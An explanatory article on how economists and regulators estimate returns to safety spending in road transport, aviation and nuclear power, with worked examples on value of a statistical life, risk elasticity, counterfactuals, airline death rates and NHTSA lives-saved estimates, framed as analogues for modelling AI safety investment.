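# Returns to safety investment in aviation, nuclear power and road transport as analogues for AI

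## What a return on safety spending is

A return on safety spending is the reduction in risk that a given amount of spending produces. Carmakers spend on airbags, airlines on pilot training, governments on inspectors, and power companies on spare cooling systems for nuclear plants. Cars, airliners and reactors became much safer over decades in which firms and governments paid for measures like these. For much of that time, engineers, economists and regulators have tried to work out how much of the improvement came from this spending, usually to help decide on the next rule or budget.

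Economists who model catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) now want the same kind of number. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even at the lowest probabilities that AI experts assign to it. They note that actual spending on AI safety is close to zero and call the underinvestment colossal. But the 10 percent is the value of removing the risk entirely, and their conclusion follows only if spending can remove a good part of it. Nobody knows how much it can. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, has to assume the percentage by which risk falls as spending rises, which is central to his model. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much AI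 safety research reduces risk, although every proposal to slow AI down for safety depends on it.

Roads, aviation and nuclear power are obvious analogues for AI because they have much of the data that AI lacks: long accident records, known amounts of activity, and prices for many safety measures. Executive orders require American transport regulators to estimate the costs and benefits of their rules in dollars. Nuclear power, unlike road transport, also resembles AI in that its worst accidents are so rare that engineers have to calculate their probability.

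### Exposure, accident rates and hazard

Exposure is the amount of activity that creates the risk, measured in vehicle-miles for roads, passenger boardings for aviation and reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) for nuclear power. The accident rate is accidents or deaths divided by exposure. If drivers in a country cover 100 billion miles in a year and 1,000 people die on its roads, the rate is 10 deaths per billion miles. If drivers later cover 200 billion miles in a year and 1,000 people still die, the rate halves to 5. In a recession, deaths may fall because people drive less, even though each mile is as dangerous as before.

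An event that can happen only once leaves no count of occurrences to divide, so modellers use the hazard, which is the chance per month that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. In Gan's illustration, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year, and the probability of catastrophe within that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), about 11 percent.

For AI, even the unit of exposure is debatable. Gan, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, separates state hazard, which builds up each month a model of a given capability is in use, from step hazard, which builds up with each advance to a stronger model. Slower development adds months of state hazard but doesn't change step hazard, so whether it increases exposure depends on which hazard accounts for most of the danger.

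### Putting lives and money on one scale

Economists compare safety with its cost using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is what people will pay for small reductions in risk, scaled up to one expected death prevented. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* gives the example of someone who will pay $1,000 to cut her yearly chance of death by one in 10,000, which implies a VSL of $10 million. Ten thousand people like her would together pay $10 million for a change that prevents, on average, one death among them, but none of them is putting a price on a particular person's life.

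The U.S. Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it keeps up to date. The department started with $2.5 million in 1993, according to its *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008). Part of the rise comes from prices and incomes, since the department adjusts the value each year for inflation and raises it by one percent for each percent of growth in real earnings. Another part comes from new evidence. The value for 2007 was $5.8 million, but in 2013 a panel of economists advised the department to rely only on recent wage studies that used a complete census of deaths at work, and the average of the nine studies it kept was $9.1 million for 2012. As a result, a rule could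 fail a comparison of costs and benefits in 2008 and pass in 2013 even if it saved the same number of lives.

Wage studies estimate how much more employers have to pay for dangerous jobs, other things being equal. The department then applies the result to travellers of every age and income, most of whom the studies didn't cover. Economists call this benefit transfer, so the VSL already rests on a modest transfer. A modeller who puts a road-safety figure into a model of AI is also making a transfer, in the wider sense of applying a relationship measured in one field to another. The department acknowledges that its estimate is imprecise and tells analysts to repeat their calculations with $5.4 million and $13.4 million, on either side of a central value of $9.6 million (in 2015 dollars). If the range has kept its proportions, it now runs from about $8 million to just under $20 million.

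The VSL is also reliable only for small risks. The department assumes that willingness to pay rises in proportion to the risk, and warns that this assumption breaks down once the payment becomes a substantial part of a year's income. Jones multiplies a VSL of $10 million by a 1 percent risk of death from AI, which is a hundred times the risk in the department's example. The result is $100,000 a person, more than a year's American output per head. He treats this sum as a first pass and spreads the payment over a decade or two, and his full model accounts for each further cut in consumption hurting more than the last. Still, no one has observed people deciding how much to pay to avoid a risk that large.

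The cost per life saved is the cost of a measure, minus savings such as fewer wrecked cars, divided by the deaths it prevents. Many measures also prevent injuries, which the Department of Transportation converts into fractions of a death. A serious injury counts as 0.105 of a death, or about $1.5 million at the current value of a statistical life (VSL). The cost per life saved is also the VSL at which a measure would break even, so the two figures can be compared directly. In the department's view, this comparison only makes officials more or less confident that a measure is worth having, and the VSL is not a pass-or-fail threshold.

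Cost per life-year instead divides a measure's cost by the years of life gained. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, values one such year at $600,000 to $800,000 when he discounts later years at 3 percent, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026). A measure that costs $10 million per death prevented costs about $430,000 per discounted year of life if its beneficiaries would otherwise have lost 40 years each, and about $2.2 million if they would have lost five. The second figure is well above Viscusi's range, so the measure looks like poor value in that case. The choice of divisor can therefore change a ranking of safety measures considerably.

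In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency said it would stop putting dollar values on the health benefits of air-pollution controls while it considered other techniques, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). The agency said its earlier estimates conveyed too much certainty.

### An invented example

Suppose 1,000 people a year die on a country's roads when nobody spends anything on safety. The government can spend in tranches of $1 billion a year, and it funds the most effective measures first, so each tranche prevents fewer deaths than the one before. Traffic stays constant, so deaths and the accident rate rise and fall together.

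| Spending a year | Deaths a year | Deaths prevented by the latest $1 billion | Average cost per life saved | Marginal cost per life saved | Elasticity of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1,000 | – | – | – | – |
| $1 billion | 600 | 400 | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | undefined |
| $2 billion | 400 | 200 | $3.3 million | $5 million | 0.33 |
| $3 billion | 300 | 100 | $4.3 million | $10 million | 0.5 |
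| $4 billion | 250 | 50 | $5.3 million | $20 million | 0.5 |

The first two columns show the dose-response relationship, which is how much risk falls with each further amount of spending. The other columns are calculated from these two by division. The average return is the risk reduction per dollar over all spending so far. After four tranches, the government has spent $4 billion and prevented 750 deaths, so its average return is about 188 deaths prevented per billion dollars, or $5.3 million per life saved. The marginal return is the risk reduction per dollar from the next amount spent. Once the government has spent $3 billion, the next billion prevents 50 deaths, at $20 million each.

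The elasticity of risk is the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by one percent. Going from $3 billion to $4 billion raises spending by 33 percent and cuts deaths from 300 to 250, or by 17 percent, so the elasticity is 17 divided by 33, or roughly 0.5. The first tranche has no elasticity in this sense, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

At a VSL of $14.2 million, the programme as a whole is worth having, because it saves 750 lives, valued at more than $10 billion, for $4 billion. A minister who looks at the average cost of $5.3 million per life will keep all four tranches. But the fourth tranche costs $1 billion and saves lives valued at $710 million, so a minister who looks at the marginal cost will stop at three, or at two if she uses the low end of the department's range. The elasticity is 0.5 for both the third and fourth tranches, so an adviser who looks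 only at elasticity has no reason to think the return has fallen.

The elasticity stays level because it equals the marginal return multiplied by current spending and divided by the remaining risk. As the government spends more, the marginal return and the remaining deaths both fall while spending rises, and in this example the changes roughly cancel. Simple percentages are imprecise for steps this large. Logarithms give elasticities of 0.58, 0.71 and 0.63 for the same three steps, which still don't show that each billion saves half as many people as the last.

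An elasticity is therefore not enough to set a budget. A larger country might also spend $3 billion with an elasticity of 0.5 but lose 3,000 people a year. Its next billion would prevent 500 deaths at $2 million each, which is a bargain, while the smaller country's next billion was a waste. The right budget also depends on the size of the remaining risk and the value of the lives, which are the other two factors in Jones's formula for AI.

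An elasticity depends on how much is already being spent, which is a further difficulty with borrowing one from a mature industry. The invented deaths follow the same kind of curve that Jones assumes for AI, in which part of the risk (here 200 deaths) remains whatever anyone spends and each equal tranche of spending halves the rest. On a smooth version of that curve, when the country spends $10 million a year, saving a life costs roughly $1.8 million, about as little as anywhere on the curve. The elasticity there is still only about 0.006, because a one percent increase in spending is just $100,000. If AI safety spending really is close to zero, an elasticity from an industry that has spent heavily for fifty years could be badly wrong for it, and the direction of the error is hard to guess without knowing the curve.

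The percentage reduction in risk also depends on how risk is measured. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a rule that moves compute (the chips and data centres on which AI runs) from customers to safety research. Customers give up as much as 11.5 percent of the services they would have had over the period, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. Gan computes this return on safety spending from other people's risk judgments, not from data on what safety research has achieved. The reduction is about a third when risk is measured as a probability and almost half when it is measured as cumulative hazard. The two measures give nearly the same percentage when the risk is small, as with a driver's chance of dying on the road this year, so road safety researchers seldom need to say which they use.

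### What would have happened otherwise

The table shows the number of deaths at each level of spending with everything else constant, which no real analyst knows. A real analyst sees deaths fall from 400 to 300 in the years after a government adds its third billion. To work out how many deaths the money prevented, she needs the counterfactual, which is the number of deaths there would have been without it. If better trauma care would have brought deaths down to 340 anyway, the third billion prevented only 40 deaths, at $25 million each, far above the VSL. If growing traffic would have pushed deaths up to 450, the same records of spending and deaths would mean that the billion prevented 150, at $6.7 million each.

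Technical progress raises a subtler version of the problem. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, points to a warning in Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to regulatory analysis. If technology would probably have changed without a rule, an analyst who assumes otherwise will overstate both the rule's benefits and its costs. Suppose carmakers would have fitted a device to half their cars without any rule. The rule then caused only half of the expense and saved only half of the lives. An analyst who attributes all of both to the rule will get the cost per life saved about right, but will double the number of lives the rule saved. This error is acceptable when judging whether a device is good value, but not when estimating how far regulation lowers risk.

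The evidence on the three industries comes in several kinds. Some researchers follow trends in accident rates across decades and countries. Engineering accounts, such as those of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimate the effect of each safety device and add up the lives saved. Before-and-after comparisons look at countries that adopted a new road policy, and natural experiments use changes in enforcement, inspection or ownership that had little to do with the accident trend. Case histories cover safety programmes inside an industry. Where accidents are too rare to count, engineers model the risk from the failure rates of parts and people. Economists have ranked many measures by cost per life saved. Researchers also study whether drivers and travellers respond to a safety measure in ways that undo it, and whether attackers do so by changing their method or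 target. All of these kinds of evidence face the question of what would have happened otherwise.

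## Accident rates over time and across richer and poorer countries

Road deaths per person usually rise while a poor country grows richer and fall once it is rich. Deaths per person equal vehicles per person multiplied by deaths per vehicle, and as incomes grow, the first ratio rises while the second falls. An invented country with 50 vehicles per 1,000 people and 200 deaths a year per 100,000 vehicles loses 10 people in every 100,000 each year. When it has 200 vehicles per 1,000 people and 80 deaths per 100,000 vehicles, it loses 16. When it has 500 vehicles per 1,000 people and 20 deaths per 100,000 vehicles, it loses 10 again, even though deaths per vehicle have fallen by nine-tenths.

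In 1949 the statistician R. J. Smeed showed that deaths per vehicle fall as vehicles per person rise, a regularity that road safety researchers call Smeed's law. One reason is that fewer people walk when more of them travel in vehicles, and a pedestrian is more likely to die in a crash than a passenger. Deaths per person equal deaths per vehicle times vehicles per person, so they can rise even while deaths per vehicle fall. If deaths per vehicle fall by about two-thirds of a percent for each one percent rise in vehicles per person, an eightfold rise in vehicles per person comes with a quarter of the deaths per vehicle and twice the deaths per person. Under a fixed relationship like this, deaths per person would keep rising as long as vehicles per person did. In most rich countries they began to fall in the early 1970s, so something besides the number of vehicles must have changed.

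### Where road deaths turn down

Kopits and Cropper (2003), in *Traffic Fatalities and Economic Growth*, used records from 88 countries for 1963 to 1999 to estimate the income at which road deaths per person stop rising and start to fall. They related the logarithm of deaths per person to the logarithm of income per person, using a line of ten straight segments so that the slope could change as a country grew richer. They gave each country its own baseline, so the estimates come from changes within countries over time and aren't distorted if a country's police always miss the same share of road deaths. They also included a separate time trend for each region to account for changes in death rates that income doesn't capture. The 2005 journal version, which has the same title, uses the same countries, years and kind of model.

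Deaths per person peak at an income of about $8,600 a head, in 1985 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. Norway and the United Kingdom had incomes slightly above that in 1974. The table gives the percentage change in each ratio when income rises by one percent, excluding the trend over time.

| Income per person (1985 dollars) | Vehicles per person | Deaths per vehicle | Deaths per person |
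|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | +1.57 | −0.87 | +0.70 |
| $8,000 | +0.82 | −0.88 | +0.07 |
| $15,000 | +0.19 | −1.22 | −1.00 |

The last column comes from a separate equation, so it isn't exactly the sum of the other two. At $4,000 per person, vehicle ownership grows much faster than deaths per vehicle fall. Around $8,000, the two effects roughly cancel. At $15,000, vehicle ownership hardly grows any more, so deaths per person fall almost as fast as deaths per vehicle.

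For India, Kopits and Cropper estimate 360 deaths per 100,000 vehicles when income per person is $1,200 and 120 when it is $4,400. Their estimates also imply that vehicles per person increase about fivefold over that income range, so deaths per person rise by roughly three-quarters even though deaths per vehicle fall by two-thirds. Between $20,000 and $30,000, deaths per 100,000 vehicles fall only from 25 to 15, but vehicles per person grow by just 8 percent, so deaths per person fall by about a third.

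The estimated turning point depends on the model. It drops to $6,100 if Kopits and Cropper assume one worldwide time trend instead of regional ones, and it ranges from $4,800 to $10,800 across their eight versions of the model. A country whose income grows by 4 percent a year would take about 20 years to get from $4,800 to $10,800.

For questions about spending, the trend at constant income matters more than the turning point. At a constant income, road deaths per person fell by about 1.5 percent a year in high-income countries, but rose by about 2 percent a year in India and 1 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. Over 36 years, a decline of 1.5 percent a year adds up to a fall of more than 40 percent that rising income does not explain. That fall includes any effect of seat-belt laws or better roads beyond what income itself brings, along with the effect of everything else that changed in rich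 countries over the period.

The forecasts that Kopits and Cropper built on the curve allow a rough test of it. They expected road deaths worldwide to rise 26 percent, from 957,000 in 2010 to 1.2 million in 2020, and did not expect India's death rate to start falling until 2042. The World Health Organization and the World Bank drew on these forecasts for a joint report in 2004, according to Resources' *Traffic Death Around the World*. The United Nations' *Improving global road safety* (2026) gives a latest estimate of 1.19 million deaths a year, close to the forecast for 2020, but it reports a fall of 5 percent since 2010. The totals agree only because the United Nations puts deaths in 2010 at about 1.25 million, far above the number Kopits and Cropper forecast.

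Kopits and Cropper warned that they were assuming the policies of 1963 to 1999 would continue. More than half of the member states have reduced their road deaths, and ten halved them within a decade. Deaths can evidently fall sooner than the curve implies, though it isn't possible to tell from a world total whether policy was the reason.

Low- and middle-income countries still account for 92 percent of road deaths. The other 8 percent, about 95,000 deaths a year, occur in high-income countries. People in low- and middle-income countries face up to three times the risk of dying on the road, despite having far fewer vehicles. Kopits and Cropper had forecast a similar gap in risk for 2020, with 7.8 deaths per 100,000 people in high-income countries and 19 elsewhere.

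Income alone is not enough to bring road deaths down. The United States, for example, is among the richest countries in the world but has more road deaths per person than most of its peers. Between 1975 and 1998, deaths per person fell by 27 percent in the United States, 43 percent in France, 58 percent in Sweden and 63 percent in Canada. The ratio of the American death rate to the Canadian one roughly doubled over that period.

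Higher vehicle ownership in the United States may explain some of the gap in death rates, but it can hardly explain why the gap doubled, because ownership grows slowly in countries this rich. In 1999 Americans owned 779 vehicles per 1,000 people and Canadians owned 585, which would make the American death rate a third higher if deaths per vehicle were equal. Japan's death rate also fell relatively little, by 25 percent. Higher income lets a country spend more on safety, but its voters and governments still have to choose to do so.

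### Death risk per flight

Airline safety has improved faster than road safety. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) measures the death risk per boarding, which is the share of passenger boardings that end in the passenger's death, including deaths from deliberate attacks. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives the results by decade.

| Period | Boardings per death | Times safer than the period before |
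|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | – |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 2.1 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 1.7 |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 2.9 |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 1.7 |

The risk of flying fell 39-fold in about half a century, or roughly 7 percent a year. The largest gain came when flying was already very safe, and the last gain took about half as long as the others. In the invented road example, 200 deaths a year remained whatever the government spent, but fifty years of airline data show no sign of such a minimum.

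Death risk per boarding, like deaths per vehicle, can fall while total deaths rise, but total airline deaths have fallen too. In *Forty-five years of airline safety analysis*, the aviation journalist David Learmount counts 2,230 deaths in 1985 and 420 in 2025, although airlines now carry about four times as many passengers as in 1980. But 1985 was the worst year on record, so starting there exaggerates the decline. Averages from the data firm Cirium also show a fall, from 680 passenger deaths a year in the 2000s to 304 in the 2010s and 137 in the five years to 2024, though some of those five were pandemic years with little flying.

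Barnett and Reig Torra also sort countries into three groups by their safety records. In 2018–2022 the risk was about one death per 80 million boardings in each of the first two groups. In the third it was 36.5 times the first group's, or about one death per 2.2 million boardings, which is close to the world average around 2000. Because the groups are based on safety records, some gap between them is built in, and the gap doesn't measure the effect of income or regulation.

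The groups mix rich and middle-income countries. China is in the first group with western Europe and North America, and India and the Philippines are in the second with Singapore and Qatar. A middle-income country can evidently run airlines about as safe as a rich country's, perhaps because airlines everywhere buy the same few types of aircraft and train pilots to international standards, whereas car drivers do neither. At the less safe end, the danger is concentrated in a few operators. Gullström (2026), in *Världens mest osäkra flygbolag*, went through all 154 airlines that the European Union now bans and found that more than 400 people have died in accidents on them since 2016.

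These comparisons are based on few deaths, so a single crash can change them substantially. The two safer groups had 153 passenger deaths in 2018–2022, and 123 of them were in one China Eastern crash in 2022. Without that crash, the groups' death risk would have been about one in 400 million. In 2025, Air India 171 crashed at Ahmedabad and killed 241 people on board, more than the two groups together had lost in those five years.

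The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, counted 51 accidents on 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight were fatal, and 394 people died on board, up from 244 in 2024 (IATA, 2026). Air India 171 and a PSA Airlines jet that collided with a helicopter in Washington account for 77 percent of the 2025 deaths. Despite the rise in deaths, fatal accidents have become less frequent over five-year periods, falling from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

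IATA's other measure, fatality risk, weights each accident by the share of people on board who died, so a crash that kills half of them counts as half an accident. According to IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), its five-year average fell from 0.21 per million flights in 2016 to 0.12 in 2019, and was 0.12 again in 2025. At Barnett's 7 percent a year, it would have fallen by about a third between 2019 and 2025. But 0.12 per million flights is equivalent to only about 20 crashes without survivors in five years, and chance alone can easily move a count of 20 by four or five. The trade magazine FlightGlobal once declared that the improvement had stopped in 2003, but the decade from 2008 brought the largest gain in the table.

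There is no full count for 2026 yet, and several of the year's worst events would barely affect it. A Colombian air force transport crashed in March, killing 69 people, and a small Cessna crashed near Juba, South Sudan, in April, killing 14. Neither should appear in IATA's totals, which exclude military flights and aircraft under 5,700 kilograms. On 30 September a flydubai co-pilot allegedly attacked his captain with an axe, planning to crash into a terminal at Tel Aviv's airport. Another pilot, a cabin crew member and several passengers restrained him, according to Hindustan Times' *Flydubai incident probe*, and the aircraft landed safely in Saudi Arabia, so death rates would treat the flight like any other safe landing.

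### What a trend cannot separate

None of these series includes data on safety spending, so a modeller cannot use them alone to estimate how accident rates respond to it. Barnett suggests that collision-avoidance systems, training and the work of regulators and accident investigators all helped make flying safer, but he and Reig Torra set out to measure the trend, not to explain it.

Income makes it harder to estimate the effect of safety spending, because richer people will pay more for safety. Controlling for income therefore removes some of the effect of spending, but an analyst who doesn't control for it credits spending with everything else that growth brings. Better hospitals, for example, save some people who would have died of their injuries, but they don't prevent crashes. As people move into cities, they drive more slowly and live nearer to an emergency room, but more of them walk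 beside heavy traffic.

The mix of travellers changes too. Kopits and Cropper attribute part of the fall in deaths per vehicle to people switching from walking and motorcycles to cars. Data for 32 countries from 1963 to 2002 suggest that the later fall in deaths per person came mainly from fewer pedestrian deaths. Safer crossings could explain that, but so could people walking less, which would not be a return on safety spending.

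The mix of aircraft has a similar effect in aviation. African airlines had 9.4 accidents per million flights in 2021–2025, more than seven times the world rate. But a larger share of their flights are on turboprops, which worldwide have nearly four times as many accidents per flight as jets. The African accident rate is about five and a half times the world rate for jets and about four times for turboprops.

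Comparing types of flying within the same countries holds income and hospitals roughly constant. In the European Union, 116 people died in air accidents in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU aviation deaths soar to 116 in 2025, mostly private flights*. Four of them died in commercial air transport and 109 in private, training and other non-commercial flights, although airlines carry far more people. National wealth cannot explain that difference. Stricter rules and greater spending on airline safety probably explain some of it, but private pilots also have less experience, fly smaller aircraft and often fly without a second pilot.

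The effects of technology and learning are the hardest to separate from those of spending. FlightGlobal credits most of the gains in airline safety to better technology and more reliable equipment. Airlines would have bought some of that equipment even without a safety motive, since an engine that fails less often also costs less to keep in service. An airline in a poor country that buys a modern jet benefits from decades of spending elsewhere, so its own country's safety budget is a poor guide to its accident rate.

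Learning from accidents also requires someone to investigate them and publish the findings. By IATA's count, states completed only 63 percent of the accident reports they owed for 2019–2023, and African states completed 19 percent. The former Soviet states in the Commonwealth of Independent States had the highest completion rate, 81 percent, but their airlines still have nearly twice the global accident rate.

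The same airline accident record gives very different elasticities of risk with respect to safety spending, depending on what a modeller assumes. If spending rose tenfold over the period, the 39-fold fall in risk gives an elasticity of about 1.6, calculated with logarithms. If spending only doubled, the elasticity is 5.3. If spending rose tenfold but risk would have fallen at half the pace without the increase, the elasticity is 0.8.

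## Counting lives saved by car safety standards

Since 1975, NHTSA analysts have estimated how many deaths seat belts, air bags and other safety devices prevent by comparing cars that have each device with cars that don't. The national death rate would not isolate these effects, because roads, drivers and hospitals also changed while carmakers were fitting the devices. From time to time, the analysts combine their estimates into a national total, which covers pickups, SUVs and vans as well as passenger cars. Most of the devices are linked to the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which new vehicles in the United States have had to meet since 1968.

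### From one device to a national total

*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) explains the method with an example of 1,000 unbelted drivers who die in frontal collisions with other vehicles, in cars with 1960 technology. Energy-absorbing steering columns reduce such deaths by 12.1 percent, which leaves 879. Lap and shoulder belts reduce the remaining risk by 42 percent, which leaves 510 deaths. Frontal air bags cut the risk for belted drivers by another 25.3 percent, which leaves 381. NHTSA's analysts estimate percentages like these from real crashes. They start by comparing vehicles built just before a model received the device with those built just after.

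Police records contain only the 381 deaths, so Kahane does the calculation in reverse. If belts prevent 42 of every 100 deaths, 58 people still die, so each belted driver who died represents 1/0.58, or about 1.72, drivers who would have died without a belt. Without belts, the 510 deaths would have been 879, so belts saved 369 lives. In general, a device that reduces the risk of death by a fraction *e* saves D × *e*/(1 − *e*) lives, where D is the number of deaths among people who used it.

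The result is sensitive to *e*. If belts reduced risk by 35 percent instead of 42, the same 510 deaths would imply 275 lives saved, a quarter fewer.

The order in which Kahane removes the devices changes how many lives he credits to each one, though not the total, so there is no single number for the lives saved by belts. He removes the newest first, so he takes away air bags before belts. If he removed only the belts and left the air bags and steering columns in place, 381 deaths would become 657, and he would credit belts with saving 276 lives instead of 369. For the same reason, NHTSA's official estimate of the lives belts saved in 2012 is 12,174, while Kahane's is 15,485.

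Kahane applied the method to the federal census of fatal crashes, which began in 1975, and extended the estimates back to 1960. He estimated that the devices saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. Belts accounted for 56 percent of the 27,621 lives saved in 2012, air bags for 2,930 lives and the steering columns for 2,407. That year 21,696 occupants died, and Kahane estimates that 49,214 would have died without the devices, which therefore prevented 56 percent of potential occupant deaths. In 1980, when few people wore belts, the share was 11 percent.

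*Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) gives the most recent total, more than 860,000 lives saved by safety devices in the United States from 1968 to 2019. Almost 250,000 of those lives were saved in the last seven years of that period, including 40,099 in 2019. The International Transport Forum reports an American road death rate of 11 per 100,000 people for 2019, or about 36,100 deaths, so the devices prevented roughly 53 percent of the road deaths that would otherwise have occurred that year. The share among car occupants must be higher, because the 36,100 include pedestrians and motorcyclists, whom these devices rarely save.

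### Cost per life saved, year by year

NHTSA's contractors estimate the cost of safety equipment by taking cars apart. They weigh each component, work out the cost of its materials, labour and tooling, and multiply that by 1.51 to cover the manufacturer's fixed costs and the dealer's markup (Simons 2017, *Cost and Weight Added by the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*). The average passenger car of model year 2019 had $2,428 worth of safety equipment beyond what was standard in 1965. This equipment weighed 239 pounds, so Simons and colleagues also count the extra fuel needed to carry it.

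Buyers and drivers paid $38 billion for all this in 2019, of which $1.4 billion was for fuel. From 1968 to 2019 they paid $1.05 trillion, and Simons and colleagues value the benefits at $17.3 trillion, both in 2019 dollars. The benefits include preventing injuries and damage to cars as well as deaths. At NHTSA's values per person, deaths account for about a third of the benefit of the crashes and injuries prevented in 2019. Counting economic losses such as medical bills and lost output, but not lost quality of life, the benefits are $3.7 trillion, three and a half times the cost.

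Dividing each year's cost by the lives saved that year shows how the average changed.

| Year | Cost of equipment and fuel (2019 dollars) | Lives saved | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | $4.3 billion | 812 | $5.24 million |
| 1975 | $6.3 billion | 3,051 | $2.08 million |
| 1980 | $6.5 billion | 4,576 | $1.43 million |
| 1990 | $13.0 billion | 11,806 | $1.10 million |
| 1995 | $22.5 billion | 16,208 | $1.39 million |
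| 2002 | $26.6 billion | 25,615 | $1.04 million |
| 2009 | $25.1 billion | 26,791 | $0.94 million |
| 2014 | $44.2 billion | 30,358 | $1.46 million |
| 2019 | $38.1 billion | 40,099 | $0.95 million |

These costs do not account for the savings from preventing crashes. At NHTSA's unit costs, the crashes prevented in 2019 would have required about $30 billion in medical care, and preventing crashes that would only have damaged vehicles saved another $20 billion. Together, these savings exceed the $38 billion cost of the equipment and fuel, so the net cost per life saved is negative.

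Buyers pay for safety equipment when they buy the car, but it protects people for as long as the car is on the road, which can be twenty or thirty years. In 1968 buyers were paying for equipment that had hardly begun to save anyone, so the steep fall in cost per life saved after that year does not mean that the equipment became five times better value. The 2009 figure is low for a similar reason. Few people bought new cars in the recession, so costs fell, while the equipment in cars already on the road kept saving lives. Once sales recovered, the cost per life saved rose by half in five years.

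Rising belt use also lowered the average cost per life saved, without carmakers having to add anything. Fewer than 15 percent of people wore belts in 1983 and more than 80 percent did by 2007, largely because states passed laws requiring it. Between 1984 and 1988 the number of lives saved each year rose from about 4,800 to 11,300, while the cost of safety equipment in a new passenger car rose by only about a fifth.

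Since 1985 the average cost per life saved has stayed between about $0.9 million and $1.5 million, roughly a tenth or less of the current value of a statistical life (VSL). This low average does not by itself show that regulators should require much more safety equipment. It combines very cheap devices, such as belts, with expensive ones that save few lives, so it is a poor guide to what the next standard would cost per life saved. Antilock brakes are the most expensive feature linked to the standards, yet NHTSA found that they prevent crashes and injuries but not deaths, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015).

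Antilock brakes are also part of electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid and has been on all new cars since model year 2012. Stability control saved 1,362 lives in 2012, when about a fifth of the cars on the road had it. At the other extreme, an upgrade to fuel systems, meant to prevent fires after rear-end crashes, saved nine. Age explains some of the difference, since newer devices are in fewer cars, but the gap is too large for age to explain all of it.

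The same data allow a crude estimate of the elasticity of risk. Between 1990 and 2010 the cost of safety equipment in a new passenger car rose from $912 to $2,270, while the risk of death in an average car fell from 74 to 46 percent of the risk in the same car without the devices. The elasticity, calculated with logarithms, is 0.53. But most cars on the road in 2010 were built years earlier. If risk responds to what carmakers were spending ten years before, the elasticity is 0.46.

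Both figures probably overstate the effect of the extra equipment, because some of the fall in risk came from people buckling belts their cars already had. They also cover a period when carmakers had proven devices to install. By 2019 belt use had levelled off at about 90 percent and most cars on the road had stability control, so the existing standards could produce few further gains.

### Voluntary and required equipment

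Carmakers would have fitted some of this equipment without any rule. Simons and colleagues estimate this voluntary share as the percentage of new cars that already had a device in the last model year before NHTSA proposed a standard. If 30 percent of new cars had the device that year, 50 percent the next year and 100 percent the year after, they count 30 percentage points as voluntary in every later year and attribute the remaining 20 points, and then 70, to the standard.

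On this basis the standards account for 56 percent of the costs from 1968 to 2019, 63 percent of the net benefits and 64 percent of the lives saved. In 2019 alone they account for 69 percent of the lives saved, or 27,723 people. The required equipment cost about $1.06 million per life saved. The voluntary equipment cost more, about $1.5 million, partly because carmakers fitted antilock brakes to most light trucks and vans before any standard required them.

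The weak point is the assumption that voluntary installation of safety devices would have stopped growing as soon as NHTSA proposed a rule. Stability control went into 17 percent of new light trucks and vans in 2004 and 49 percent in 2007, so it was spreading quickly well before it became universal. Carmakers also had reasons other than the law to improve safety. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has tested cars since 1995 to encourage designs that go beyond federal standards. If demand or ratings would eventually have put a device into most cars, the standard only brought it forward by some years. Ignoring this voluntary growth, an error the White House guide to regulatory analysis warns about, can greatly overstate how many lives regulation saved.

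Some errors instead understate the standards' contribution. A carmaker that expects a rule may fit a device before NHTSA formally proposes it, and Simons and colleagues count that as voluntary. They also acknowledge that some early equipment may not have met the later standard, in which case they give the standard too little credit. They do attribute lap belts to regulation, even though several states required them before NHTSA existed. The 64 percent is best taken as a rough guide to how much the standards contributed, and for devices that were already spreading fast it is more likely to be too high than too low.

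### What the estimates assume

Better medicine distorts these figures less than one might expect. Kahane starts from the deaths in a given year and estimates how many more people would have died without the safety devices but with the same ambulances and hospitals. A driver whom a modern trauma centre would have saved without the devices isn't counted as a life saved, as long as the percentage by which each device is estimated to reduce deaths is right for that year.

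Kahane also estimates how much other changes contributed. Occupant deaths per vehicle-mile fell by 81 percent from 1960 to 2012. The devices and greater belt use would alone have cut the rate to 44 percent of its 1960 level, and everything else would alone have cut it to 43 percent. Multiplying the two gives the 19 percent that remained. "Everything else" includes safer roads, less drunk driving, better emergency care and the ageing of the baby boomers, who drove more safely in their late twenties than in their teens. These changes had most of their effect between 1965 and 1975, while the devices had most of theirs after 1984.

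This separation depends on percentages that NHTSA measured at different times, some long ago. Follow-up studies have found that the effects of belts, frontal air bags and stability control remained stable. The test for energy-absorbing steering columns is hard to repeat because carmakers no longer build cars with rigid ones. If modern hospitals would save some of the drivers whom rigid columns used to kill, energy-absorbing columns saved fewer than 2,407 people in 2012.

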